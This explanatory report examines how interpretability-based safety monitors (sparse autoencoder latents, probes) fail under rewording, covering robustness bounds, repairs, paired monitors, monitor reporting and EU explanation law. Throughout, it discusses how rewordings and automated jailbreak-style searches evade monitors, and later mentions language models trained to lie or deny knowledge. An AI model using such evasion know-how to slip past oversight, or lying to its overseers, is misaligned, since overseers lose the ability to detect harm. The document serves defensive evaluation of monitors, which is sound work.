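A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how fast a reading can change. A reading *r* has the Lipschitz constant *L* if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

To shift the reading by *d*, someone must therefore change the input by at least *d*/*L*.

The bank's password latent makes a convenient example. Its weights are (0.5, 0.0, 1.5, 1.0), its reading on the harmful request is 1.9, and the alert threshold is 1.0. For a weighted sum like this one, *L* is the length of the list of weights:

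*L* = √(0.5² + 0.0² + 1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.87

To stop the alert, the reading has to fall by 0.9, so the activation has to move by at least 0.9/1.87 = 0.48. The rewording that stopped the alert moved the activation by 0.8. Halving the weights, the constant and the threshold would halve *L*, but it would also halve the required fall of 0.9, so the bank's monitor would be no harder to evade.

This bound covers changes to the activation, but an attacker changes words, so the bank would also need a limit on how far a change of wording can move the activation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual constant does not apply directly to text, so researchers measure the change in edits instead. Someone can change a pixel in an image by a thousandth of its range, but the smallest possible change to text is one whole token. *L* must therefore be at least as large as the biggest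 shift that any single edit can cause.

Suppose inserting "not" can move a reading by 3. Then *L* is at least 3 per edit, and a reading 0.9 above its threshold is safe against at most 0.9/3 = 0.3 edits, which means none. Forcing *L* down would raise that number but damage the monitor, because a good monitor should respond strongly to some single words.

The bound is even looser for deep networks, because the standard way to find *L* for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of 30 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be about a billion, even if no real text ever produced the worst case in every layer at once.

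Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, 2025) got a usable bound for small text classifiers by training them to keep the overall constant at or below 1. Dividing the winning class's lead over the runner-up by this constant, and rounding down, gives the number of edits against which a decision is safe. On news articles, 38.8% of the test texts were classified correctly with a proof that no single edit could change the result. For two edits, the figure was 13.9%.

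These are edits of single characters. Replacing "big" with "large" takes four edits, so even this harmless change lies outside the proven range. The method is fast because it needs only one run of the classifier, and it takes about a ten-thousandth of the time of earlier methods. But the classifiers were small convolutional networks, which slide a filter along the text, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave more complex models to future work.

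### Keeping rare latents active

Some sparse autoencoders have no finite *L*, even for changes to the activation. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents active. If the lowest-scoring active latent has a score of 0.4 and a change to the activation lets another latent overtake it, its reading drops from 0.4 to 0, however small the change.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* traces much of the instability of TopK SAEs to the choice of *k*. The researchers measured how often a latent that was active on a sentence stayed active on a paraphrase, focusing especially on rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of examples). A monitor would mostly watch rare latents, since few requests concern passwords or fraud.

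On GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 128 cut the share of rare latents that survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. The total number of latents in the SAE made little difference. A larger *k* puts more latents near the cut-off, where a small shift can reorder them. Latents closest to the cut-off disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest above it in 0.6%. Reconstruction error fell as *k* grew, so a developer who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would have picked the least stable one.

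During training, the researchers gave the SAE pairs of paraphrases and penalised it whenever a latent active on the first text failed to outrank, on the second, the latents just below the cut-off. This narrower fix worked better than the obvious one of training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cut-off, which quadrupled the reconstruction error, left a quarter of the latents permanently inactive, and made the surviving rare latents less stable than before.

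On sentences not used to design the repair, the share of GPT-2's rare latents that survived paraphrasing rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and reconstruction barely changed. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share rose only 1.7 percentage points from 92.9%, and for Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points. A monitor built on the repaired GPT-2 SAE would still lose a rare latent in more than 4 paraphrases out of 10. The test used ordinary paraphrases, and nobody searched for edits that would defeat the repaired SAE.

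### Making the reading respond to what matters

Stability is the wrong goal when the meaning has changed. Balogh's tests had shown readings that hardly moved when "3 doses" became "8 doses" or "left" became "right". Balogh calls these blind spots and reduces them by adding a penalty to the SAE's training. For a family of edits, such as changed numbers, let *D*₁ to *D*ₖ be the distances by which each edit moves the reading, and *D̄* their average. The penalty is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of incomes:

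*V* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*D*ᵢ − *D*ⱼ| / (2*K*²*D̄*)

Here *K* is the number of edits in the family. If one changed number moves the reading by 0.1 and another by 0.3, *V* is 0.25. If both move it by 0.2, *V* is 0. The penalty pushes the SAE to respond about equally to every edit in the family, so that no edit leaves the reading almost unchanged. An SAE that responded equally weakly to every edit would also score 0, so Balogh separately checked that the weakest responses had grown.

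With the penalty, weak responses to edits became rarer on all three models tested (GPT-2, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion). Balogh counted a response as weak if it was no stronger than the weakest fifth in the ordinary SAE. The share of edits with weak responses fell from 20% to 5.5% on Gemma and to zero on the other two. Reconstruction of ordinary text did not get noticeably worse.

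The drawback is that the reading also responds more to harmless edits. On Gemma, the average response to a changed number rose by 154%, but the response to a typing error rose by 219%, partly because typing errors and synonyms were among the edits in the training penalty. A developer could leave them out, which might help, since SAEs trained on a single family of edits remained about as uneven as before on the others.

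A fairer test of the benefit compares how far meaningful and harmless edits move the reading. With the penalty, the chance that a meaningful edit moved the reading further than a harmless one rose by 3.7 percentage points on Gemma and 4.8 on Qwen, but did not clearly change on GPT-2. The penalty also recovered some of the information about negation that Qwen's SAE had lost, raising the probe's score from 0.85 to 0.91. However, on X-ray reports that differed only in "left" and "right", a probe on Gemma's latents assigned lower confidence to the correct answer in the hardest cases.

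These gains are modest, and they partly conflict with the repair for TopK SAEs, which is meant to keep latents stable when text is reworded. A monitor needs both properties, but neither study trained for both.

### An SAE inside the model

Developers normally use an SAE to read a model's activations without affecting them. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) instead replaced the activation *h* at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ*, so every later layer used *ĥ*. They then ran automated attacks that add text to a harmful prompt until the model complies.

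Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, inserting an SAE cut the median success rate of the stronger attack from 55% to 19%, and that of the weaker one from 19% to 10%, even though the attacker had full access to the model and the SAE. Attacks prepared on the plain version of Gemma 2 9B and moved to the version with an SAE worked 0.9% of the time if the SAE used about 11 active latents per token, and 21.2% of the time if it used about 310. An SAE at a late layer stopped far fewer attacks than one at an early or middle layer.

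Inserting the SAE can also make a model answer harmful prompts that contain no attack. Gemma answered 12.2% of these prompts with the SAE placed very early in the model, and a Llama model answered 23.9% with it placed near the end. The measured benefit also depended on the judge. On three collections of ready-made attack prompts, the SAE lowered the average success rate from 23% to 16% according to one automatic judge, and from 45% to 41% according to another.

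This result is compatible with the finding that one changed token can replace most of the active latents in a reading, because the two measure different things. Saiyed and colleagues counted harmful answers and did not check whether any latent stayed active. Their attacker has to steer the whole model towards a particular answer, and fails if the reconstruction distorts the signal. Someone who wants to hide harmful behaviour from a monitor has an easier task, because the model already gives the harmful answer and only a few latents have to change. Fragile latents might even help defend against the first kind of attack, since a carefully tuned attack may fail when the latents reproduce it imperfectly.

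Putting the SAE inside the model could also help a monitor that reads the same SAE. When the SAE is at the side, the model can still use information about a password request even if the password latent is inactive. If the SAE were in the path, later layers would receive only what the active latents carry, so a wording that keeps the request out of the latents may also prevent the model from using it. This might not work, because several unlabelled latents could together carry the request while the labelled one stays at zero. Saiyed and colleagues did not run this experiment, though it would be simple.

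### Proofs over a region of inputs

When a vendor explains a decision by pointing to a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly does the work, the usual evidence is that the circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole model on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the match survives small changes to those inputs. They wanted circuits for which

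|circuit(*z*) − model(*z*)| ≤ δ

holds for every input *z* within a distance ε of the chosen examples, with δ as the tolerated difference.

No amount of sampling can prove this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore placed a copy of the circuit beside the full model, fed both the same input, and gave the pair to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. Starting from the whole network, they removed one part at a time and kept it out only if the verifier could still prove the match. For comparison, they built circuits in the same way using only sampled inputs:

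| Images | Parts in the network | Average size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that match over the region | Average size, proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
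| Runway views | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every proven circuit matches the model throughout its region by construction, and it needs only slightly more parts than a sampled circuit. Sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most stopped matching the model somewhere within a tiny region, which for the digits allowed each pixel to change by 0.01.

Using a larger region takes more time and can also make the proven circuits too large to explain much. When Hadad and colleagues let each digit pixel change by 0.05, none of the sampled circuits matched throughout the region, and the proven ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

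The digit network has 10,479 parameters, about a millionth as many as a language model with 10 billion. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the design behind current language models, remain a major challenge. The proofs also cover continuous changes, such as changes in brightness, which have no equivalent in text. A proven circuit is good evidence that a vendor's explanation doesn't just happen to fit the test inputs, but for now circuits can be proven only in networks that don't need this kind of monitoring.

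**Smoothing** scales better because it treats the model as a closed box. Instead of judging an input once, the operator adds random noise to it many times and takes the most common answer. If the top answer has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂, and the noise follows a bell curve of width σ, the smoothed answer cannot change until someone moves the input by more than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

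where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *R* is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to concept bottleneck models. These image classifiers first estimate a set of readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose the class from those concepts alone. The researchers compared these models with ordinary classifiers built on the same network, ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters). They used an image generator to make two kinds of change, shifting the numbers it generates a picture from and switching individual concepts on or off.

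Readable concepts did not reliably make the classifiers more robust. On the bird dataset, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy under the first kind of noise and larger guaranteed distances. On an easier ten-class dataset, both classifiers were almost perfect. Under direct attack, the concept-based model held up better than the ordinary one when the attacker shifted the generator's numbers, but worse when the attacker switched concepts.

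The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the concepts that an auditor reads, so someone could alter those concepts as long as the class stays the same. It also applies only to the smoothed version of the model and holds with 95% confidence. Each decision took 1,000 noisy samples. Zhang and colleagues used only generated images on which both classifiers agreed.

Researchers have smoothed text classifiers by replacing or deleting words at random. A bank could do the same with a probe, but it would have to run its assistant on hundreds of altered copies of each request. The result would be stable but not necessarily correct, because the probe could miss invoice fraud in every copy.

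### Training the model to be readable

All the repairs so far, apart from the inserted SAE, leave the monitored language model as it is. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, by Hiskias Dingeto, changes the model's own training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one layer while the model trains. Each has to recover one fact from the activation, and the total loss is

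loss = prediction loss + *w* × classifier loss

where *w* sets how much readability counts. The model can lower the second term only by storing the facts where a linear classifier can find them.

Dingeto first used artificial texts in which every fact was known. Ordinary text readers developed private codes on these texts, similar to swapping the words "honest" and "deceptive". In all five runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording from the reader. After RECAP training, the output of new text readers gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes were gone.

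The test on a real language model used Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and simple facts, such as whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text. New probes, trained separately from the classifiers in RECAP, ranked a text with the word above one without it 97 to 99% of the time, against 77 to 80% for the untreated model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, so it gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18% less probability, which would be a serious drop in performance.

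Text readers gained less from the treatment than probes did. Only 44% of the chosen words they mentioned had occurred, up from 6% on the untreated model. Dingeto therefore used a probe to check the text reader's claims. It caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. When an adversary edited true descriptions into false ones while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, the probe on the treated model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while on the untreated model it did no better than guessing.

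The protection covers only the facts chosen in advance. For other words, the treated model was no easier to check than the untreated one. The effect also wore off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stayed in use. A fact can also be readable without influencing what the model does. Replacing the activation that held the facts hardly changed the model's behaviour. A model could in principle keep "this is a password request" readable in one place and work from a copy elsewhere. Dingeto did not test larger models, or facts as vague as harmful intent.

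In the artificial setting, the performance of probes trained on one version of a model fell almost to chance after the model was trained for another 1,500 steps, although its activations still contained the information. Fitting a simple linear correction between the old and new activations restored the probes' performance without any new labels. If an operator updates the model and keeps the old probe, the probe may therefore stop working without the operator noticing.

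### Adding a second monitor

Since no single repair closes the gap, an operator may prefer to run two monitors and act on an alert from either. If each misses 10% of harmful requests, both miss the same request 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 10% of the time when they always fail together. Between these cases, the rate depends on the correlation φ between their misses:

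joint miss rate = 1% + 9% × φ

A correlation of only 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors.

Monitors tend to fail together because some requests are hard for any monitor. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy and two monitors each miss 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each monitor misses 42%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%. An attacker who can always write hard requests faces a joint miss rate of 17.6%.

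To find out which case applies, the operator runs both monitors on the same labelled harmful requests and counts the shared misses. With 1,000 requests, the result might be:

| | Probe alerts | Probe misses |
|---|---|---|
| **SAE monitor alerts** | 840 | 60 |
| **SAE monitor misses** | 60 | 40 |

Each monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 requests. They share 40 of those misses, while independent errors would produce about 10. The joint miss rate is therefore 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 5.2%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.33. A test of 100 requests would be too small, because even if the monitors shared no misses, the true joint rate could still be as high as 3%. As with a single monitor, the operator needs separate figures for each type of input.

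The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 2% of harmless requests, the pair flags between 2 and 4%. To keep the total at 2%, the operator may have to raise both thresholds, which increases the misses. A fair comparison therefore sets the pair and the single monitor to the same false alarm rate. If errors were independent, requiring both monitors to agree before sending an alert would nearly eliminate false alarms but raise the miss rate from 10 to 19%.

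Two monitors can also miss fewer cases together than they would if their errors were independent, provided each covers what the other cannot. In Dingeto's artificial texts, a probe could check a text reader's claims about facts that the activation held, but had to abstain on facts that appeared only later in the text. A second test, which changed a claim and checked whether the reconstruction got worse, could expose invented claims about those later facts, because nothing in the activation supported them. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer are likely to miss mostly the same cases.

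All these rates come from requests that were not written to evade both monitors. An attacker who knows about both will look for requests like the 40 in the corner of the table. To measure that risk, the operator has to search for wordings that get a harmful answer past both monitors.

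## What to tell the people who rely on the monitor

An operator that has searched for wordings that evade its monitors knows how they fail, but its customers usually know only that they haven't received an alert. To judge what the lack of alerts means, customers need a report on the monitors themselves.

### The contents of a monitor report

Here is what the bank might receive about its assistant, with invented figures:

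| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | A probe and SAE latents, at every token of the request and the reply |
| Behaviours covered | Requests for passwords or payments in another organisation's name |
| Misses on short requests | 0 of 300 (true rate probably below 1%) |
| Misses on long documents | 12 of 150 (8%, possibly as high as 13%) |
| False alarms | 1% of harmless requests |
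| Ordinary rewordings | 6 of 300 flagged requests lost their alert |
| Search for the worst wording | 45 of 100 flagged requests lost their alert and still got a harmful answer |
| Who ran the tests | An outside firm paid by the vendor, using its own private requests |
| Version and running time | Model 4.1; monitor on for 29 of the past 30 days |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; requests spread over several turns |

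The vendor could truthfully advertise that this monitor missed nothing in 300 tests, but an employee who pastes in a long contract needs to know the 8% figure, and there is no figure for a branch whose customers write in Polish. The report should list untested cases, because readers tend to assume that a missing line means there was no problem.

A report on a hiring screen needs different figures, since nobody can label each rejection as biased or fair. It should give each group's pass rate and number of applicants, and the confidence interval for the gap between pass rates. It should also state whether anyone looked for proxies for group membership, such as career breaks.

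Publishing all this carries a risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers if they leaked. For example, an attacker who reads that nobody tested the monitor in Polish could start there. The vendor can reduce the risk by giving the full report to the bank's security team and a shorter one to everyone else. The shorter version can leave out the 45 wordings that worked, but it should still include the 45% success rate.

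### What 300 clean tests show

If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses nothing in *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a monitor misses none of 300 test requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have missed at least one of the 300 requests more than 95% of the time. With only 30 tests and no misses, the bound is nearly 10%.

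The bound for 300 tests assumes that they are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 versions of each of 10 harmful requests. If the monitor treats all versions of a request alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 10 tests, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%. The bound also applies only to the sample as a whole. If the 300 requests cover six kinds of fraud, with 50 of each, the bound for any one kind is about 6%.

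The 1% covers only requests like those in the sample, not requests that someone has written to get past the monitor. If 1 in 200 wordings of a harmful request got past the monitor, it would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. But someone who tried 1,000 independent wordings would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works.

A search for the worst wording addresses this risk more directly but can't rule out a worse one. The report should therefore state how many attempts the evaluators made and whether they could see the model's internals.

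### The chance that an unflagged case is harmful

Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor misses 20% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 800 | 200 |
| **Harmless** | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The chance that an unflagged conversation is harmful is 200 / (200 + 989,010), or about 1 in 5,000. An employee who deals with one conversation can reasonably find that reassuring, but the security team is responsible for all the conversations and has to expect 200 harmful ones without an alert.

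The vendor could also present the result as "99.98% of unflagged conversations are harmless". That would be true, but the figure would be 99.9% even with the monitor switched off. When harm is rare, nearly any monitor does well on this measure, so customers should ask for the miss rate.

They also need an estimate of how common harm is in their own setting. Among conversations from accounts reported stolen, perhaps 1 in 10 is harmful. With the same monitor, roughly 1 in 46 of the unflagged conversations in that group would be harmful.

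### Legal rights to an explanation in the European Union

A bank can demand a monitor report in its contract with the vendor. A loan applicant the bank rejects lacks that bargaining power, but EU law gives them some rights to an explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Articles 13 and 14, the organisation that controls the data must tell people about such decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information. Article 22 generally also lets them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

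In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent information that showed her as having very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this contradicted the real assessment, so the explanation was apparently misleading.

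The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A false explanation can't satisfy that right. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible.

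A true but selective explanation might still be acceptable. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues warn that a provider has many ways to pick explanations that suit its own goals, so the lender could choose a convenient one.

The ruling limits that freedom somewhat, because the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the lender used. A lender that used sex as an input would have to disclose that. But an employer whose automated screen relies on career breaks could probably comply by citing the break, without revealing that the rule rejects far more women than men.

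The person who receives an explanation also has difficulty checking it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers. The list would have let someone compare her treatment with other people's.

The Court of Justice did not grant CK an automatic right to all this information. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A lender therefore can't refuse access just by claiming secrecy, but the applicant may have to rely on an official to check the information.

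Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring screen, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as an employer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the summary in DATUREX's *Art. 13 AI Act*, the provider's instructions to the deployer must cover accuracy, performance limits, foreseeable misuse and human oversight. They must also be complete and correct, according to the legal guide at agentliability-eu.pages.dev.

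These instructions come closest to the monitor report described above. False instructions would breach the article, and on a natural reading, instructions that left out a serious weakness the provider knew about would too. However, the article does not clearly require providers to explain individual decisions. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the draft version required transparency about how a system works in general. A provider could therefore comply without telling a rejected applicant anything.

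Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

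Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and the person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers cases in which a recruiter makes the final choice after reading the system's ranking. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

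The starting date of the Article 86 right is less clear. *Article 113* sets a general date of 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk under Annex III do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is also worded broadly enough to cover Article 86. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a rejected applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

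Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but the European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court of Justice's reasoning should also apply to it. If it does, a false explanation would not satisfy Article 86 either. A selective one still could, because the deployer decides which elements to present as the main ones. An employer might also pass on a vendor's misleading explanation in good faith.

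BEUC wants explanations to give people enough information to recognise a breach of their rights and complain to a regulator. It warns that without official guidelines, the right to an explanation could become a mere formality.

The rules on what companies tell regulators are stricter. The July amendment provides for fines when a company supervised by the AI Office, the EU's regulator for certain AI systems, answers the office's requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A rejected applicant has no equally explicit protection against an incomplete answer.

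The amendment also extends to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer could use such data to compare pass rates directly, without relying on the vendor's explanations.

### Access for outside evaluators

Regulators and customers often depend on outside evaluators to check a company's claims. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for them. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the same kinds of access determine how well an evaluator can test a monitor:

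| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this allows them to check |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send inputs, read outputs and written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off | Whether decisions differ between groups; which harmful requests get past a monitor that blocks them |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see the filters' responses and token probabilities, and fine-tune the model on their own data | The miss rate of a monitor that doesn't block anything; how its responses change when the input changes |
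| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect activations and gradients, and test the filters separately | Whether the reading is calculated correctly; whether an independent probe agrees; how well an SAE reconstructs the activations; which wordings a search using the model's internals can find |

At higher levels, evaluators also get more information about training data, safeguards and the company's own test results. All three levels give them at least 20 working days for the evaluation, and AL3 gives them more. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

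They also found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted full white-box access to a closed model. Without access to activations, an evaluator can still count a monitor's misses but can't recalculate its readings.

This matters little for some audits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, how much of the audited model the networks could access, and how many queries or examples the networks received.

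In one test, the auditors estimated how much the average predictions of small classifiers differed between two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for the larger auditors. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The difference between groups is in the outputs, so an auditor of a hiring screen should usually ask for more decisions before asking for activations.

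Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. Here, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they had. Auditors that saw the classifier's raw score and all its hidden layers ranked a manipulated response above an honest one about 69% of the time, averaged over auditor sizes and amounts of data.

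Goyal and colleagues tested a developer that supplied genuine activations for the wrong input. They did not test a developer that invents activations. An evaluator who suspects this would want to run the model independently.

The third test was lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 100 labelled transcripts and access to one hidden layer, the auditors ranked a lie above an honest reply 92% of the time. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, they did so 90% of the time. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 98%, and access to more layers added little.

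These auditors were trained on models that were told to lie about simple facts. On other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, their average score fell from 99% to 67%, even with full access and the most data. On some kinds they scored close to chance, and more training data could make them worse. Anyone reporting that a monitor scores 99% on "lies" therefore needs to state which kinds of lie the evaluators used.

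Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies can use such results to negotiate. If a company refuses to share activations, auditors may be able to compensate with more queries in a fairness audit, but probably not in a search for manipulated answers. The first two tests used tiny classifiers with five input features, so the exact trade-offs will differ for commercial systems.

### Security, trade secrets and what evaluators may publish

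Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of it. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can give deeper access without handing over the model. Evaluators can work through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers, or they can work at the company's offices. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk further, and other industries already use such measures.

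AI has precedents too. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in Britain and the United States access to several versions of their safety filters and details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable now. Some of the tools that would make AL3 safer, such as secure computing environments that protect both sides' data, are still cumbersome for large models.

This is a convincing answer to the worry about theft, but a confidentiality agreement that protects a company's designs can also keep an unfavourable result from its customers. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access, yet customers may need to know about a result that would damage the company's reputation. One possible solution is the approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where an authority or court sees the confidential material and the company doesn't have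 the final say on what stays secret.

Restrictions on outside investigators can be tight. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of OpenAI's July breach, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

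Some of these limits may have been reasonable after a serious security incident, but they affect how far people can rely on the findings. Where a monitor report names who ran the tests, it should therefore also state how long the evaluators had, what access they asked for and did not get, and whether the company could remove findings before publication.
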